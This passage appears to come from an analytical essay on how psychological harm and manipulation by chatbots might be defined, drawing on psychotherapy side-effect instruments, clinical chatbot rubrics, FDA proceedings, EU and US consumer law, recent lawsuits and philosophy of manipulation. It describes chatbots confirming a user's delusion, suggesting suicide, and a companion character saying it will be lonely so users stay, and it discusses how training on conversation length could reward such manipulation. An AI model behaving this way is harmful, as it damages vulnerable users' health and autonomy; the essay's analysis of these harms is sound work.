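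Suppose a patient in therapy for depression starts sleeping badly. *Side effects of the metacognitive training for depression* calls this an unwanted event, whatever the cause. If noisy neighbours caused it, no further label applies. If therapy caused it and the therapist did everything correctly, it is a side effect, also known as an adverse treatment reaction. If it happened because the therapist used the method badly, it is the result of malpractice. The depression may also be getting worse, which counts as deterioration of the illness and may have nothing to do with the therapy. *Assessing the unwanted*, a systematic review of the available instruments, recommends reserving "negative effects" for unwanted events that psychotherapy causes, because researchers have used that term and "side effects" interchangeably.

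The psychiatrist Michael Linden turned these distinctions into a checklist for therapists. As *Evaluating the UE‐ATR Checklist* describes it, the therapist first looks for 16 kinds of unwanted event, such as worsening symptoms or a treatment that drags on. For each event, the therapist chooses the context in which it developed, for example the choice of topic or the relationship with the patient. The therapist then rates how closely the event is related to treatment, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (related), and how severe it is:

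1. mild, without consequences
2. moderate, with some impact
3. noticeable, with minor consequences
4. severe, with significant consequences
5. extremely severe, requiring hospital treatment or threatening life

Scoring cause and severity separately is useful because a single "harm score" would blur the two. A suicide attempt can be extremely severe but unrelated to therapy, while therapy may be the sole cause of an hour that is only mildly unpleasant.

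Clinical trials add a formal category for the worst outcomes. *Efficacy, moderators and mediators of cognitive behavioural analysis system of psychotherapy (CBASP)*, the protocol for a trial with depressed inpatients, defines an adverse event as any disadvantageous incident, including trouble between patient and therapist. An event is "serious" if it results in death, a threat to life, hospital treatment, or significant or permanent disability. Therapists judge the cause, and the lead investigators and a safety board check their judgements.

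That check matters because therapists are judging their own work. In the trial described in *Walk-and-talk versus conventional psychotherapy for men with depressive symptoms*, psychologists filled in an adapted version of Linden's checklist after every session but reported only events they considered related or probably related to the intervention. If a psychologist wrongly attributed an event to something outside therapy, it would go unreported. *The preliminary development and psychometric properties of the Psychotherapy Side Effects Scale* cites research in which nearly 80% of negative outcomes were not effectively identified, and a review in which only 4% of trials of psychological treatments reported adverse events. A developer that reviews its own chatbot's conversations has a similar conflict of interest.

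Patients can report the negative effects of treatment themselves using the Negative Effects Questionnaire, which has 32 items in six groups: symptoms, quality of treatment, dependency, stigma, hopelessness and failure. Items include "I felt more worried" and "I lost faith in myself". For each item, respondents mark whether it happened, rate its impact from 0 to 4, and say whether the treatment or other circumstances caused it. *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* presents this version, which was developed with 653 people, over a third of whom reported unpleasant memories, stress or anxiety.

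The share of patients reporting at least one negative effect varies widely. *Negative effects of psychotherapy* cites rates of 50.9%, 58.7% and 92.9% from different investigations. In *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program*, which used another scale, 92.3% of inpatients with chronic depression reported at least one, and 45.2% reported dependence on their therapist. About 6% reported malpractice, partly because they felt the therapist had forced them into exercises such as role-playing. These studies differ in patients, treatments and questions, so the figures don't establish how often therapy injures people.

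Patients' judgements about what made them better or worse are also difficult to check. Of the former day-hospital patients surveyed in *Few negative effects of psychotherapy in a psychiatric day hospital*, 19% felt worse than before therapy, and 60% of those blamed only other circumstances. Of the 65% who felt better, 88% gave therapy at least part of the credit. These judgements may be right, but people who like their therapist may also be quick to excuse the therapy, and users who like a chatbot may be quick to excuse the chatbot.

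### Distress that therapists expect

Other treatments besides exposure therapy also involve temporary distress. A patient who describes an assault for the first time may leave the session shaken. If every such episode counted as harm, then by the inpatient figures above, therapy would be harmful to nearly everyone, including those who recovered.

Clinicians usually discount distress caused by a therapy exercise because the patient agreed to the exercise, the therapist expected the distress and can respond to it, and the distress passes while the benefit lasts. Serious-event criteria exclude it unless something much worse follows. The day-hospital survey compared patients' lives after therapy with their lives before it, so it would not record a miserable session in the third week if the patient had recovered by the end. The same patient could, however, report increased worry on the Negative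 Effects Questionnaire and attribute it to treatment.

Whether temporary distress counts as harm depends partly on the instrument used, and researchers have not settled the question. According to *No pain, no gain revisited*, the field still lacks a clear definition of negative effects and a standard way of measuring them. The paper also raises the possibility that a questionnaire listing only bad experiences leads patients to expect them.

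Excusing distress because it is temporary is dangerous, since a careless therapist can always claim that the pain is part of the cure. The category of side effects partly guards against this. It covers harm caused by correct treatment, so a therapist cannot rule out harm by showing that they followed the method.

### What the tools need

Each of these instruments depends on information that a single chatbot reply does not supply.

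| Tool | Baseline | Source | Time | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSM diagnosis | The person's usual functioning | Interview | At least two weeks for major depression, six months for generalised anxiety | Usually left open, though PTSD requires a traumatic event |
| Linden's checklist | Condition before the event | Therapist who knows the patient | Sessions over weeks or months | Therapist rates it from 1 to 5 |
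| Negative Effects Questionnaire | Patient's own memory | Patient | During or after treatment | Patient chooses treatment or other circumstances |
| Randomised trial | Measurements at the start and a control group | Questionnaires and interviews | Set by the trial | Comparison between groups |

A randomised trial comes closest to showing how people would have fared if they had been treated differently, but it measures effects on groups. A trial could show that blunt feedback makes novelists slightly more miserable on average without showing how it affected the novelist in conversation (A).

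Linden's checklist works fairly well for that novelist. The devastation is an unwanted event and clearly related to the reply. One bad evening would score 1 or 2 for severity, while abandoning a career would probably score 4. The closest category would be a side effect if the model had read the manuscript properly, or malpractice if it had skimmed three chapters and invented the rest of the plot. The novelist could also complete an adapted questionnaire, where "I lost faith in myself" might fit well. Adapting it would not be hard, since *School-based social skills group training (SKOLKONTAKT™)* used it in a school programme by changing "treatment" to "intervention" and "therapist" to "group trainer".

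Self-report would work badly in (D), because the user may be delighted that the model confirmed their belief. A clinician could immediately call the confirmation bad practice, but would find it much harder to judge how much damage it did, because the user already held the belief and it might have grown stronger anyway. "Possibly related" may be the strongest causal rating anyone could justify.

A system that sees only the text of one conversation cannot establish:

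- how the user was sleeping, working and getting on with people before it began
- whether distress lasted beyond the last message
- whether drugs, a physical illness or some event outside the conversation explains the symptoms
- whether the user's account of their life is accurate
- what would have happened after a different reply

Some of these limits are less severe for the chatbot than for a classifier reading the transcript afterwards. The chatbot can ask how long the user has been awake and whether anyone is with them. If it remembers earlier conversations, it may notice a change over several weeks. The chatbot still depends on what the user chooses to type.

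Therapy researchers have used the Vanderbilt Negative Indicators Scale to judge taped sessions, with raters scoring 42 signs of trouble, including poor technique and a poor relationship between therapist and patient. *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* reports that the scale's first evaluation covered only two samples, of 10 and 18 patients, and that agreement between raters was very uneven. Errors in technique had the strongest association with how patients fared, but few correlations remained after the researchers allowed for other effects.

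### Clinical rubrics for chatbots

Several groups have recently tried to turn clinical judgement into scores for chatbot conversations, and clinicians have helped OpenAI define categories such as emotional reliance. In most of the published tests, a language model plays the user and clinicians rate the chatbot's replies.

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reported fairly poor agreement between individual clinicians in an early version. They gave matching ratings 48% of the time on whether the chatbot had detected the risk, and 36% of the time on whether it had taken appropriate action. The automated judge was far too lenient, rating 88% of the behaviour as best practice, compared with 46% for clinicians. It never used the rating "actively damaging", which clinicians chose 7% of the time.

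The later validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), had three clinicians rate each of 90 conversations on five dimensions. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 (interval 0.71 to 0.82). The early match rates were not corrected for chance, so comparing them with this figure does not show how much the test improved. In the most common kind of disagreement, which made up 27.5% of the total, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm".

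*SAFE-Teen* (2026) covers a wider range of adolescent mental health conversations. Ten clinicians took part, and three independently rated each conversation, first deciding whether each criterion applied and then whether the chatbot had met it. Their agreement was 0.55 on alpha, another chance-corrected measure. The paper attributes the disagreement to real differences in clinical judgement about when a criterion applies, and suggests that the clinicians' values, priorities and training contributed. In calibration sessions, the clinicians agreed that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective. If so, a longer rubric would remove only some of the disagreement.

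Psychological harm is hardest to define near the clinical threshold. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) asked clinical and other professionals whether they accepted its definitions for five levels of user risk. Only 66.7% accepted the definition of "Early Signs", the level between ordinary distress and clinical risk, which is below the usual standard of 80%. At least 83% accepted each of the other definitions. Conversations about bad reviews and lonely evenings would often fall near the "Early Signs" level.

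Automated safety scores can come reasonably close to an expert's. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), a model's scores agreed with a psychiatrist's at 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison used only one psychiatrist, and the results from *SAFE-Teen* suggest that another might have scored quite differently.

The agreement scores of 0.77 for suicide responses and 0.28 for major depression do not show that judging chatbots is easier than diagnosing people, because the VERA-MH clinicians all read the same transcripts, whereas clinicians in the field trials held separate interviews, in which a patient might tell them different things. The rubrics also grade conduct, which makes them useful for writing conduct clauses, but they do not measure psychological harm. A clinician can agree that the chatbot should have asked about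 suicidal plans without knowing whether the omission hurt anybody, and no one is hurt when the user is simulated.

### The FDA and therapy chatbots

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. On 6 November 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) defined mental illness by the DSM-5 standard of significant distress or disability, a threshold that psychiatrists debate.

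The FDA gave its Digital Health Advisory Committee a hypothetical case in which a doctor prescribes a chatbot that provides therapy at home to a patient with major depression who is often tearful and refuses to see a therapist. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members wanted trials to go beyond the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and include daily functioning, patients' own reports and the rate at which the device missed safety events. They also wanted stronger comparisons than a waiting list, and clear ways for clinicians and patients to report adverse events after launch. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that existing measures would not be enough and new ones were needed. The risks it lists include worsening symptoms and unhealthy parasocial relationships, meaning one-sided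 attachments to a chatbot that the user treats as a person.

Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee how his team had handled some of the problems of text. During a randomised trial of the team's chatbot, Therabot, a classifier looked for signs of crisis, people reviewed every message, and staff contacted participants when necessary. Participants' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved strongly. This is encouraging evidence for a supervised therapy chatbot, but the same supervision would be expensive for a general-purpose product with hundreds of millions of users.

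The FDA has yet to turn the committee's advice into rules. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), which covers all kinds of medical devices. The paper grades risk by how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by how bad the consequences could be, from limited to severe (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Assessors would test the finished product, not just the underlying model. The FDA says on its page for the paper that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The paper has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026) found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices as of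 29 September.

Most chatbots fall outside this system because their makers do not offer them as treatment. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting was not about broadly available AI tools. Several speakers disliked the distinction. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research centre, argued that wellness products and medical devices overlap, and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Earlier in the hearing, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot, had argued that such products can remain low-risk under the existing rules and should not face overly prescriptive new ones.

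The distinction could determine whether anybody records what happens to the user in (D). If an authorised therapy device confirmed the delusion and the user ended up in hospital, the manufacturer might have to report it to the FDA. The device rules would not require a report from the maker of a general-purpose chatbot that gave the same reply.

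## Psychological injury in product safety and liability law

A chatbot that its maker does not offer as treatment may still be a consumer product, and consumer law has long dealt with injuries. Liability law lets injured people claim compensation, product safety law keeps dangerous goods off the market, and consumer protection law penalises unfair or deceptive business practices. Lawmakers developed most of this law with burns, poisonings and lost money in mind, and have had to decide how far it should cover psychological injuries.

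### What the EU compensates

The clearest threshold is in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. A chatbot released earlier could probably still come under the new rules after a major update, because a substantially modified product counts as new. Software is a product under the directive, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Claimants don't have to show that the company was careless, only that the product was defective and caused one of these types of damage:

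- death or personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health"
- damage to property, with exceptions for the defective product itself and for property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

Under an explanatory recital, doctors must recognise and certify the psychological damage, and it must affect the person's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require therapy or medical treatment. Courts should take the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) into account. Because the recital requires only that the damage could need treatment, someone who never saw a therapist may still have a claim.

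The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), written by a group of law professors, concludes that anxiety or negative feelings below this threshold are not covered. It adds that the phrase may be narrower than the general concept of damage in some countries' law. Claimants can still sue under national law, for example for negligence.

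Once a claimant has passed the threshold, courts can award money for distress as part of pain and suffering, if national law allows it. So the novelist in conversation (A) could not claim for one terrible evening alone, but if the verdict led to a depressive illness, that evening might increase the award.

The retired engineer who spends his savings on a worthless theory of gravity could not claim under the directive for that loss alone, because it is pure economic loss. He would need a doctor to certify that he had developed a disorder, and the savings could then count only if he lost them as a result of it.

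Requiring a medical diagnosis passes much of the difficulty to doctors. Clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials often disagreed about who had major depression, so a claim near the threshold could depend on which doctor the claimant sees. But the court would at least have a named doctor who examined the claimant and whom lawyers can question, while a rater has no such person to rely on.

### Whether a companion chatbot is a product

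The directive covers software supplied as an online service, but it does not cover services as such. The European Law Institute proposes to distinguish the two by asking who is using the software. Someone who drives their own car is using a product, while a taxi passenger is buying a service from a company that uses one. For software, the institute would ask who chose it for the purpose, who decides when it runs, who enters the input and who checks the output.

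In the institute's example, a lonely person asks a companion chatbot for advice, and it strongly suggests suicide as a solution. The person attempts suicide and is severely injured. The institute treats the chatbot as a product when assessing the provider's liability. It calls its general test tentative until the EU's Court of Justice rules, but says that a defective companion chatbot offered to consumers would "clearly" qualify.

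Developers might instead argue that a chatbot only provides information, which the directive excludes. The Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. The institute illustrates the limits of this exclusion with a horseradish poultice that should stay on the skin for eight minutes. If a user mistakenly writes "eight hours" in a post and a platform merely displays it, the platform is in the same position as a newspaper. But the platform can be liable for the burned skin if its own AI generates a recipe with that mistake. A chatbot's replies are generally much closer to the AI-generated recipe.

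### What people are entitled to expect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect rather than what the claimant expected. They also consider the needs of the intended users, so a companion app for teenagers would have to be safer than one for adults. A product is not defective just because a better one exists, so a decent answer would not be treated as harmful only because an excellent one was possible.

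A developer cannot avoid liability through a careful usage policy alone. Under the European Union's product liability directive, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and contracts cannot exclude liability to an injured person. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, including the predictable behaviour of children. A statement that users should not rely on the chatbot for emotional support would therefore be a weak defence for an app whose character tells users it will be lonely without them.

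The directive leaves national courts to decide what people may expect from a chatbot. The European Law Institute's example is whether the public is entitled to expect that a chatbot will not encourage suicide. I would be surprised if a court said no. Conversation (B) is harder, because some adults choose a companion app so that somebody will miss them.

It is also unclear whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits. The answer could decide a case like (A), where honest criticism helps many writers and devastates a few. The institute accepts that the flexible definition makes outcomes hard to predict, and warns that harm alone does not prove a defect, particularly because some software errors are unavoidable.

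### Who has to prove what

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be very difficult for a chatbot user without access to the company's records, so the directive allows a claimant with a plausible case to ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.

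Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the user in (D) goes to hospital with a psychotic episode after the model confirms that the television presenter is sending messages. The diagnosis should establish the damage, and the transcript is good evidence of a defect. Causation is harder to prove because the user held the belief before the conversation. If the court accepted that causation was too difficult to prove in the ordinary way, the user would still have to show that the confirmation was a likely cause of the episode. A clinician's rating of "possibly related" would probably not be enough. The company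 could also try to show that the user had been deteriorating for weeks and would have gone to hospital anyway.

Chatbots add another complication because they often cause harm through a person's own decision. The European Law Institute points out that when a user attempts suicide after a chatbot suggests it, the user's own act is also a cause, and bullying elsewhere may have contributed to it. National law decides how to treat such combinations of causes, so the same conversation could lead to compensation in one EU country and none in another.

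The directive protects any natural person injured by a defective product, not only the user, so the brother in (C) could in principle bring a claim over the guilt letter. He would need a medically recognised injury, though, and would have to persuade the court that helping with such a letter makes a chatbot defective. His sibling's decision to send the letter would also make causation harder to prove.

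A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time. Countries may remove this defence for some products. Where it remains, the defence should become less useful to chatbot makers as evidence about delusions and dependence accumulates, because it does not matter whether the company knew about the research.

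### Safety rules before anyone is hurt

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation, requires businesses to sell only safe consumer products. It took effect on 13 December 2024 and fills gaps left by more specific EU rules. It covers risks to mental as well as physical health, and its preamble cites the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being.

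This concept of health is much broader than the standard a claimant has to meet under the liability directive. A companion app that made thousands of users slightly more isolated might present a health risk under the regulation, although none of them could claim compensation. The difference is reasonable because a manufacturer assessing a product before sale has no patient to diagnose and must consider the possible effects on a whole group of users. However, the regulation's definition of a product does not mention software, so it is less certain than the directive to apply to a stand-alone chatbot.

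Under the directive, a product is presumed defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules, and the preamble lists the regulation as a source of those rules. If a company ignored a foreseeable mental health risk before release, a later claimant could therefore have an easier case. The EU's AI Act, which bans some manipulative systems, may have a similar effect.

US product safety law is less useful for addressing psychological injury. The Consumer Product Safety Act covers articles that create a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. Its wording does not rule out mental illness, but regulators have mostly applied it to physical hazards such as fires and choking. The Act is also hard to apply to chatbots because it was written for articles. Some states have passed separate statutes on companion chatbots.

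### Emotional harm and unfair practices

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair" business practices without showing that a product was defective. It explained the term in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress later wrote the main test into law. A practice is unfair if it causes a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

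The injury is usually financial, although unwarranted health and safety risks also count. According to the FTC's statement, emotional impact and other subjective harms "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". For example, the FTC would not seek to ban an advertisement merely because it offends some viewers' tastes or beliefs. A footnote allows for an exception in extreme cases where tangible injury can be clearly shown, and compares them with harassing late-night calls from debt collectors.

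Financial loss could therefore matter more than sadness in a case about (B). If the character's loneliness only makes users feel guilty at bedtime, the FTC's 1980 approach gives it little reason to act. If the same line persuades them to keep paying for a subscription they wanted to cancel, they lose money, and a small loss to each of many people can count as substantial. The company would reply that users enjoy the character and can leave whenever they like, but the FTC also acts against sellers who exploit an obstacle to free choice. The statement's examples include sellers who exert undue influence on very susceptible buyers, such as seriously ill cancer patients.

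The FTC had political reasons to be careful in 1980. According to a later FTC speech, the agency had alarmed Congress in the 1970s by using its unfairness power to legislate against perceived violations of public policy. The think tank TechFreedom (2022) argued that the FTC should still address subjective harms through individual cases rather than general rules. Individual cases let an agency look closely at the facts, but people may get hurt before a company learns what it should have done.

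### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

K.G.M. v. Meta was the first of many lawsuits over social media addiction to produce a verdict. The claimant, Kaley, a 20-year-old woman, said her addiction to social media began in childhood and worsened her mental health problems. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

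Her lawyers focused on design, arguing that features such as autoplay led to longer and less intentional use. The European Law Institute's summary of the verdict also includes failure to warn users. The lawyers had a legal reason to focus on design, since Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online companies from liability for content that other people post. A chatbot developer would probably find it harder to use this protection, because its own model writes the replies.

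The "substantial factor" test is important for psychological injuries. The jury did not have to find that Kaley was healthy before she started using Instagram, or that the apps were the only cause of her problems. It also did not have to decide how many hours of scrolling amount to addiction for everyone else. The same approach might help a user who was already unwell, like the one in (D).

MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July, so an appeal court could still draw the line between design and other people's content differently.

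State governments have since obtained much larger sums from Meta. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) describes an August settlement with dozens of states, in which Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and change how its platforms work. In New Mexico's separate suit, a jury found thousands of violations, which added up to a penalty of $375 million, and the judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restricted AI chatbots and required warnings.

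### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they also allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others.

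Eight states allege that OpenAI violated state consumer protection laws, partly by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and not adequately disclosing risks it knew about. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) compares this strategy to the one that won $942 million from Meta, the total of the two New Mexico awards. The strategy helps in cases of psychological harm because a state can concentrate on what the company knew and told the public, and may not need to prove that a particular conversation made a particular teenager ill. Private claimants usually have to prove something like that, including the parents in Raine v. OpenAI, who say ChatGPT coached their son into suicide.

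The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections. As of mid-October, no court had ruled on the allegations.

An agreeable manner is harder to define as a defect than autoplay. A company can switch autoplay off, but a chatbot that never agreed with anyone would be useless, and upset users often need sympathy. A court that ordered OpenAI to make ChatGPT less agreeable would soon need a more specific instruction, and writing one would pose much the same problem as drafting a model spec.

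### What a developer can borrow

Consumer law rarely defines harm fully. Lawmakers instead set a threshold for the injury, decide who must prove what, and rely on lawsuits and regulators to correct mistakes. When Congress banned "unfair methods of competition" in 1914, it thought listing them all would be an endless task. The FTC quotes a 1931 Supreme Court judgment that accepted that courts would have to work out the term's meaning case by case.

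Developers can use parts of this method before they release a model.

| Legal device | What a developer can do before release | What needs a court |
|---|---|---|
| Medical threshold | Treat replies likely to cause or worsen a diagnosable condition as the most serious category | Deciding whether this person was injured |
| Public expectations | Ask users and clinicians what they should be able to expect, and test the model against it | Deciding what people are *entitled* to expect when they disagree |
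| Foreseeable use | Test with children, people in crisis and users who ignore the warnings | Deciding whether a real user's behaviour was foreseeable |
| Presumptions | Treat a feature as unsafe if its logs are missing or it failed a required test | Forcing an unwilling company to disclose evidence |
| Correction | Record complaints and change the model | Awarding compensation and ordering changes the company opposes |

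The burden of proof may be the most useful thing to copy. Suppose a product team wants the companion character in (B) to say that it will be lonely. If the safety team has to prove that the line harms people, the line will probably stay, because nobody can prove much about a feature that has not been released. The product team would have to test the line before release if it were required to show that users can easily say goodnight and leave. The company can decide which team has the burden of proof without deciding whether the guilt a user feels at bedtime is a psychological injury.

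A developer would be mistaken to use the medical threshold as the minimum for caring about a user. Courts use the threshold to decide who gets compensation, and a low one could bring them a very large number of disputes. Rewording a cruel reply takes much less effort than a lawsuit, so a developer can reasonably try to prevent distress that no court would compensate.

Courts are also slow. Kaley says the harm began in her childhood, and she was 20 when the jury reached its verdict. Chatbot developers can change a model several times a year, so by the time a court rules on a reply, they will often have replaced the model that produced it.

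## What makes influence manipulative

People object to manipulation even when it leaves nobody worse off, whereas consumer law mostly starts from an injury. A man who learns that his sister faked a cancer scare to make him stop smoking may be furious with her even if he is healthier. A clause against manipulation therefore has to describe a way of influencing people. Philosophers have proposed several descriptions, and the choice between them affects whether the lonely companion in conversation (B) and the guilt letter in (C) count as manipulative.

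The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics Irving might use to get Tonya to change her plans. He could make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the advantages of his own plan, make her doubt her judgment or threaten to end the friendship. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, and a good definition would cover them while leaving out rational persuasion and coercion. Most philosophers prefer not to define manipulation simply as wrongful influence. Under that definition, a rater would have to decide whether an attempt at influence was wrong before deciding whether it was manipulative.

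### Four philosophical accounts

On one account, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal "Drink Coke" message, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. But Irving's tactics don't bypass Tonya's reason in this sense, because she still thinks about what to do. The user in (B) likewise decides whether to stay, and the brother in (C) decides whether to go to rehab.

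Broadening the account to cover any non-rational influence would class both conversations as manipulation, but also graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs and dressing smartly for a job interview. Treating some emotional appeals as rational would exclude the pictures, but would require explaining which appeals are rational.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits a lot of online technology. In (B), the user can see the words but may not know why they are there. If the developer kept the line because test users who saw it stayed longer, the user would have little chance of finding out. If the user chose a "clingy" personality from a menu, little is hidden.

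The letter in (C) would not be manipulative on this account, since the brother will know who sent it and what the sender wants. That is hard to accept, because guilt trips are a standard example of manipulation and their targets usually notice them. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing either. Some defenders reply that the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, or at least deniable, but the teenager's intention is obvious.

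A third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. (B) involves slight pressure and (C) involves more. The best counterexample is Iago, who manipulates Othello by leaving a handkerchief where it will make him suspicious of his wife. This puts no pressure on anybody. Most philosophers who discuss pressure accept this and say only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Even that may be too broad. A woman who honestly tells her husband that she will leave if he keeps drinking puts him under heavy pressure, but she is also telling him something he needs to know.

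Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, proposed the fourth account in 1996. On his account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and credits it with avoiding the counterexamples that seriously weakened rival accounts, but rejects it.

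On Noggle's account, whether (C) is manipulative depends on what the letter says. If the brother stole their mother's savings to buy drugs, guilt is a fitting response. The letter is manipulative if it blames him for her stroke and the sibling knows he had nothing to do with it. A chatbot could use this distinction to help the user write about what the brother actually did.

In (B), a user who feels guilty because they believe the character will be lonely is probably mistaken about the software, but a user who treats the character as fiction is no more mistaken than someone who cries at a film.

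Emotional blackmail is the main difficulty for Noggle's original account. If Irving truthfully tells Tonya that he will end their friendship if she goes ahead with her plan, her belief is correct and her worry is appropriate, yet most people would call the threat manipulative. Noggle replied in 2025 that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgment, which is also a mistake. But it may not always work that way, since Tonya might sensibly decide that the friendship matters more than her plan.

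Defenders also disagree about whose standard applies. Suppose the sibling sincerely but wrongly blames the brother for the stroke. The sibling is not manipulating him on Noggle's 1996 version, which requires the manipulator to regard the belief or emotion as faulty, but is on an objective version. A chatbot would have to judge the user's sincerity to apply Noggle's version and the facts of a family quarrel to apply the objective one.

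| Account | (B) Lonely companion | (C) Guilt letter | Best counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, read strictly | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Guilt trips, which work through the target's own deliberation |
| Hidden influence | Manipulative if the reason for the line is concealed | Not manipulative | The nagging teenager |
| Pressure | Slightly manipulative | Manipulative | Iago's handkerchief |
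| Falling short of an ideal | Manipulative if the user takes the loneliness as real | Manipulative if the guilt is undeserved | A sincere threat to end a friendship |

Some philosophers combine the accounts and say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen have argued that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will work. On Cohen's view, cases resemble the clearest examples of manipulation to varying degrees, and there is no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, identifying what people object to in the influence matters more than agreeing on a definition. For (B), that could be a false claim about feelings or a concealed commercial motive, and a policy can name either without using the word "manipulation".

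### When nobody meant to manipulate

Many of these accounts assume a manipulator with intentions. But suppose an app automatically tests thousands of notifications and keeps those that make people spend more. It may end up with one that works by making users feel guilty, even though no employee chose to use guilt.

The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator only needs to intend to get someone to do something and be reckless about how they do it. Michael Klenk proposes that manipulators disregard whether their method shows people any good reason to do what the manipulator wants. Either view could apply to a developer who tests only whether the notification increases spending.

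Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, looked for features that researchers might test for directly in an AI system. They identified four:

- **Incentive:** the behaviour increases the reward that the system receives during training.
- **Intent:** one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
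- **Harm:** the influence is bad for the person, which requires a baseline for comparison.

Suppose the developer in (B) trains the character to keep conversations going. The lonely reply makes the user feel guilty, so the user stays, and the longer conversation earns the model a higher reward. The model has an incentive to influence the user's state of mind because that state lies on a causal path from the model's action to its reward. Researchers can draw this path as a diagram before anyone has used the app. But a model may never learn to exploit such an incentive, and a model without one can still copy manipulative behaviour from novels and web pages in its training data.

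Intent is supposed to separate a systematic pattern from an accident. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot saying once that it is lonely when a user says goodnight is weak evidence of intent. Under one formal definition, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them, judged by the system's own goals and its model of the world. Researchers can't easily extract such a model from a chatbot. A more practical test might be to retrain the chatbot without rewarding longer conversations. If it stops saying it is lonely at bedtime, it probably said so before because doing so prolonged conversations.

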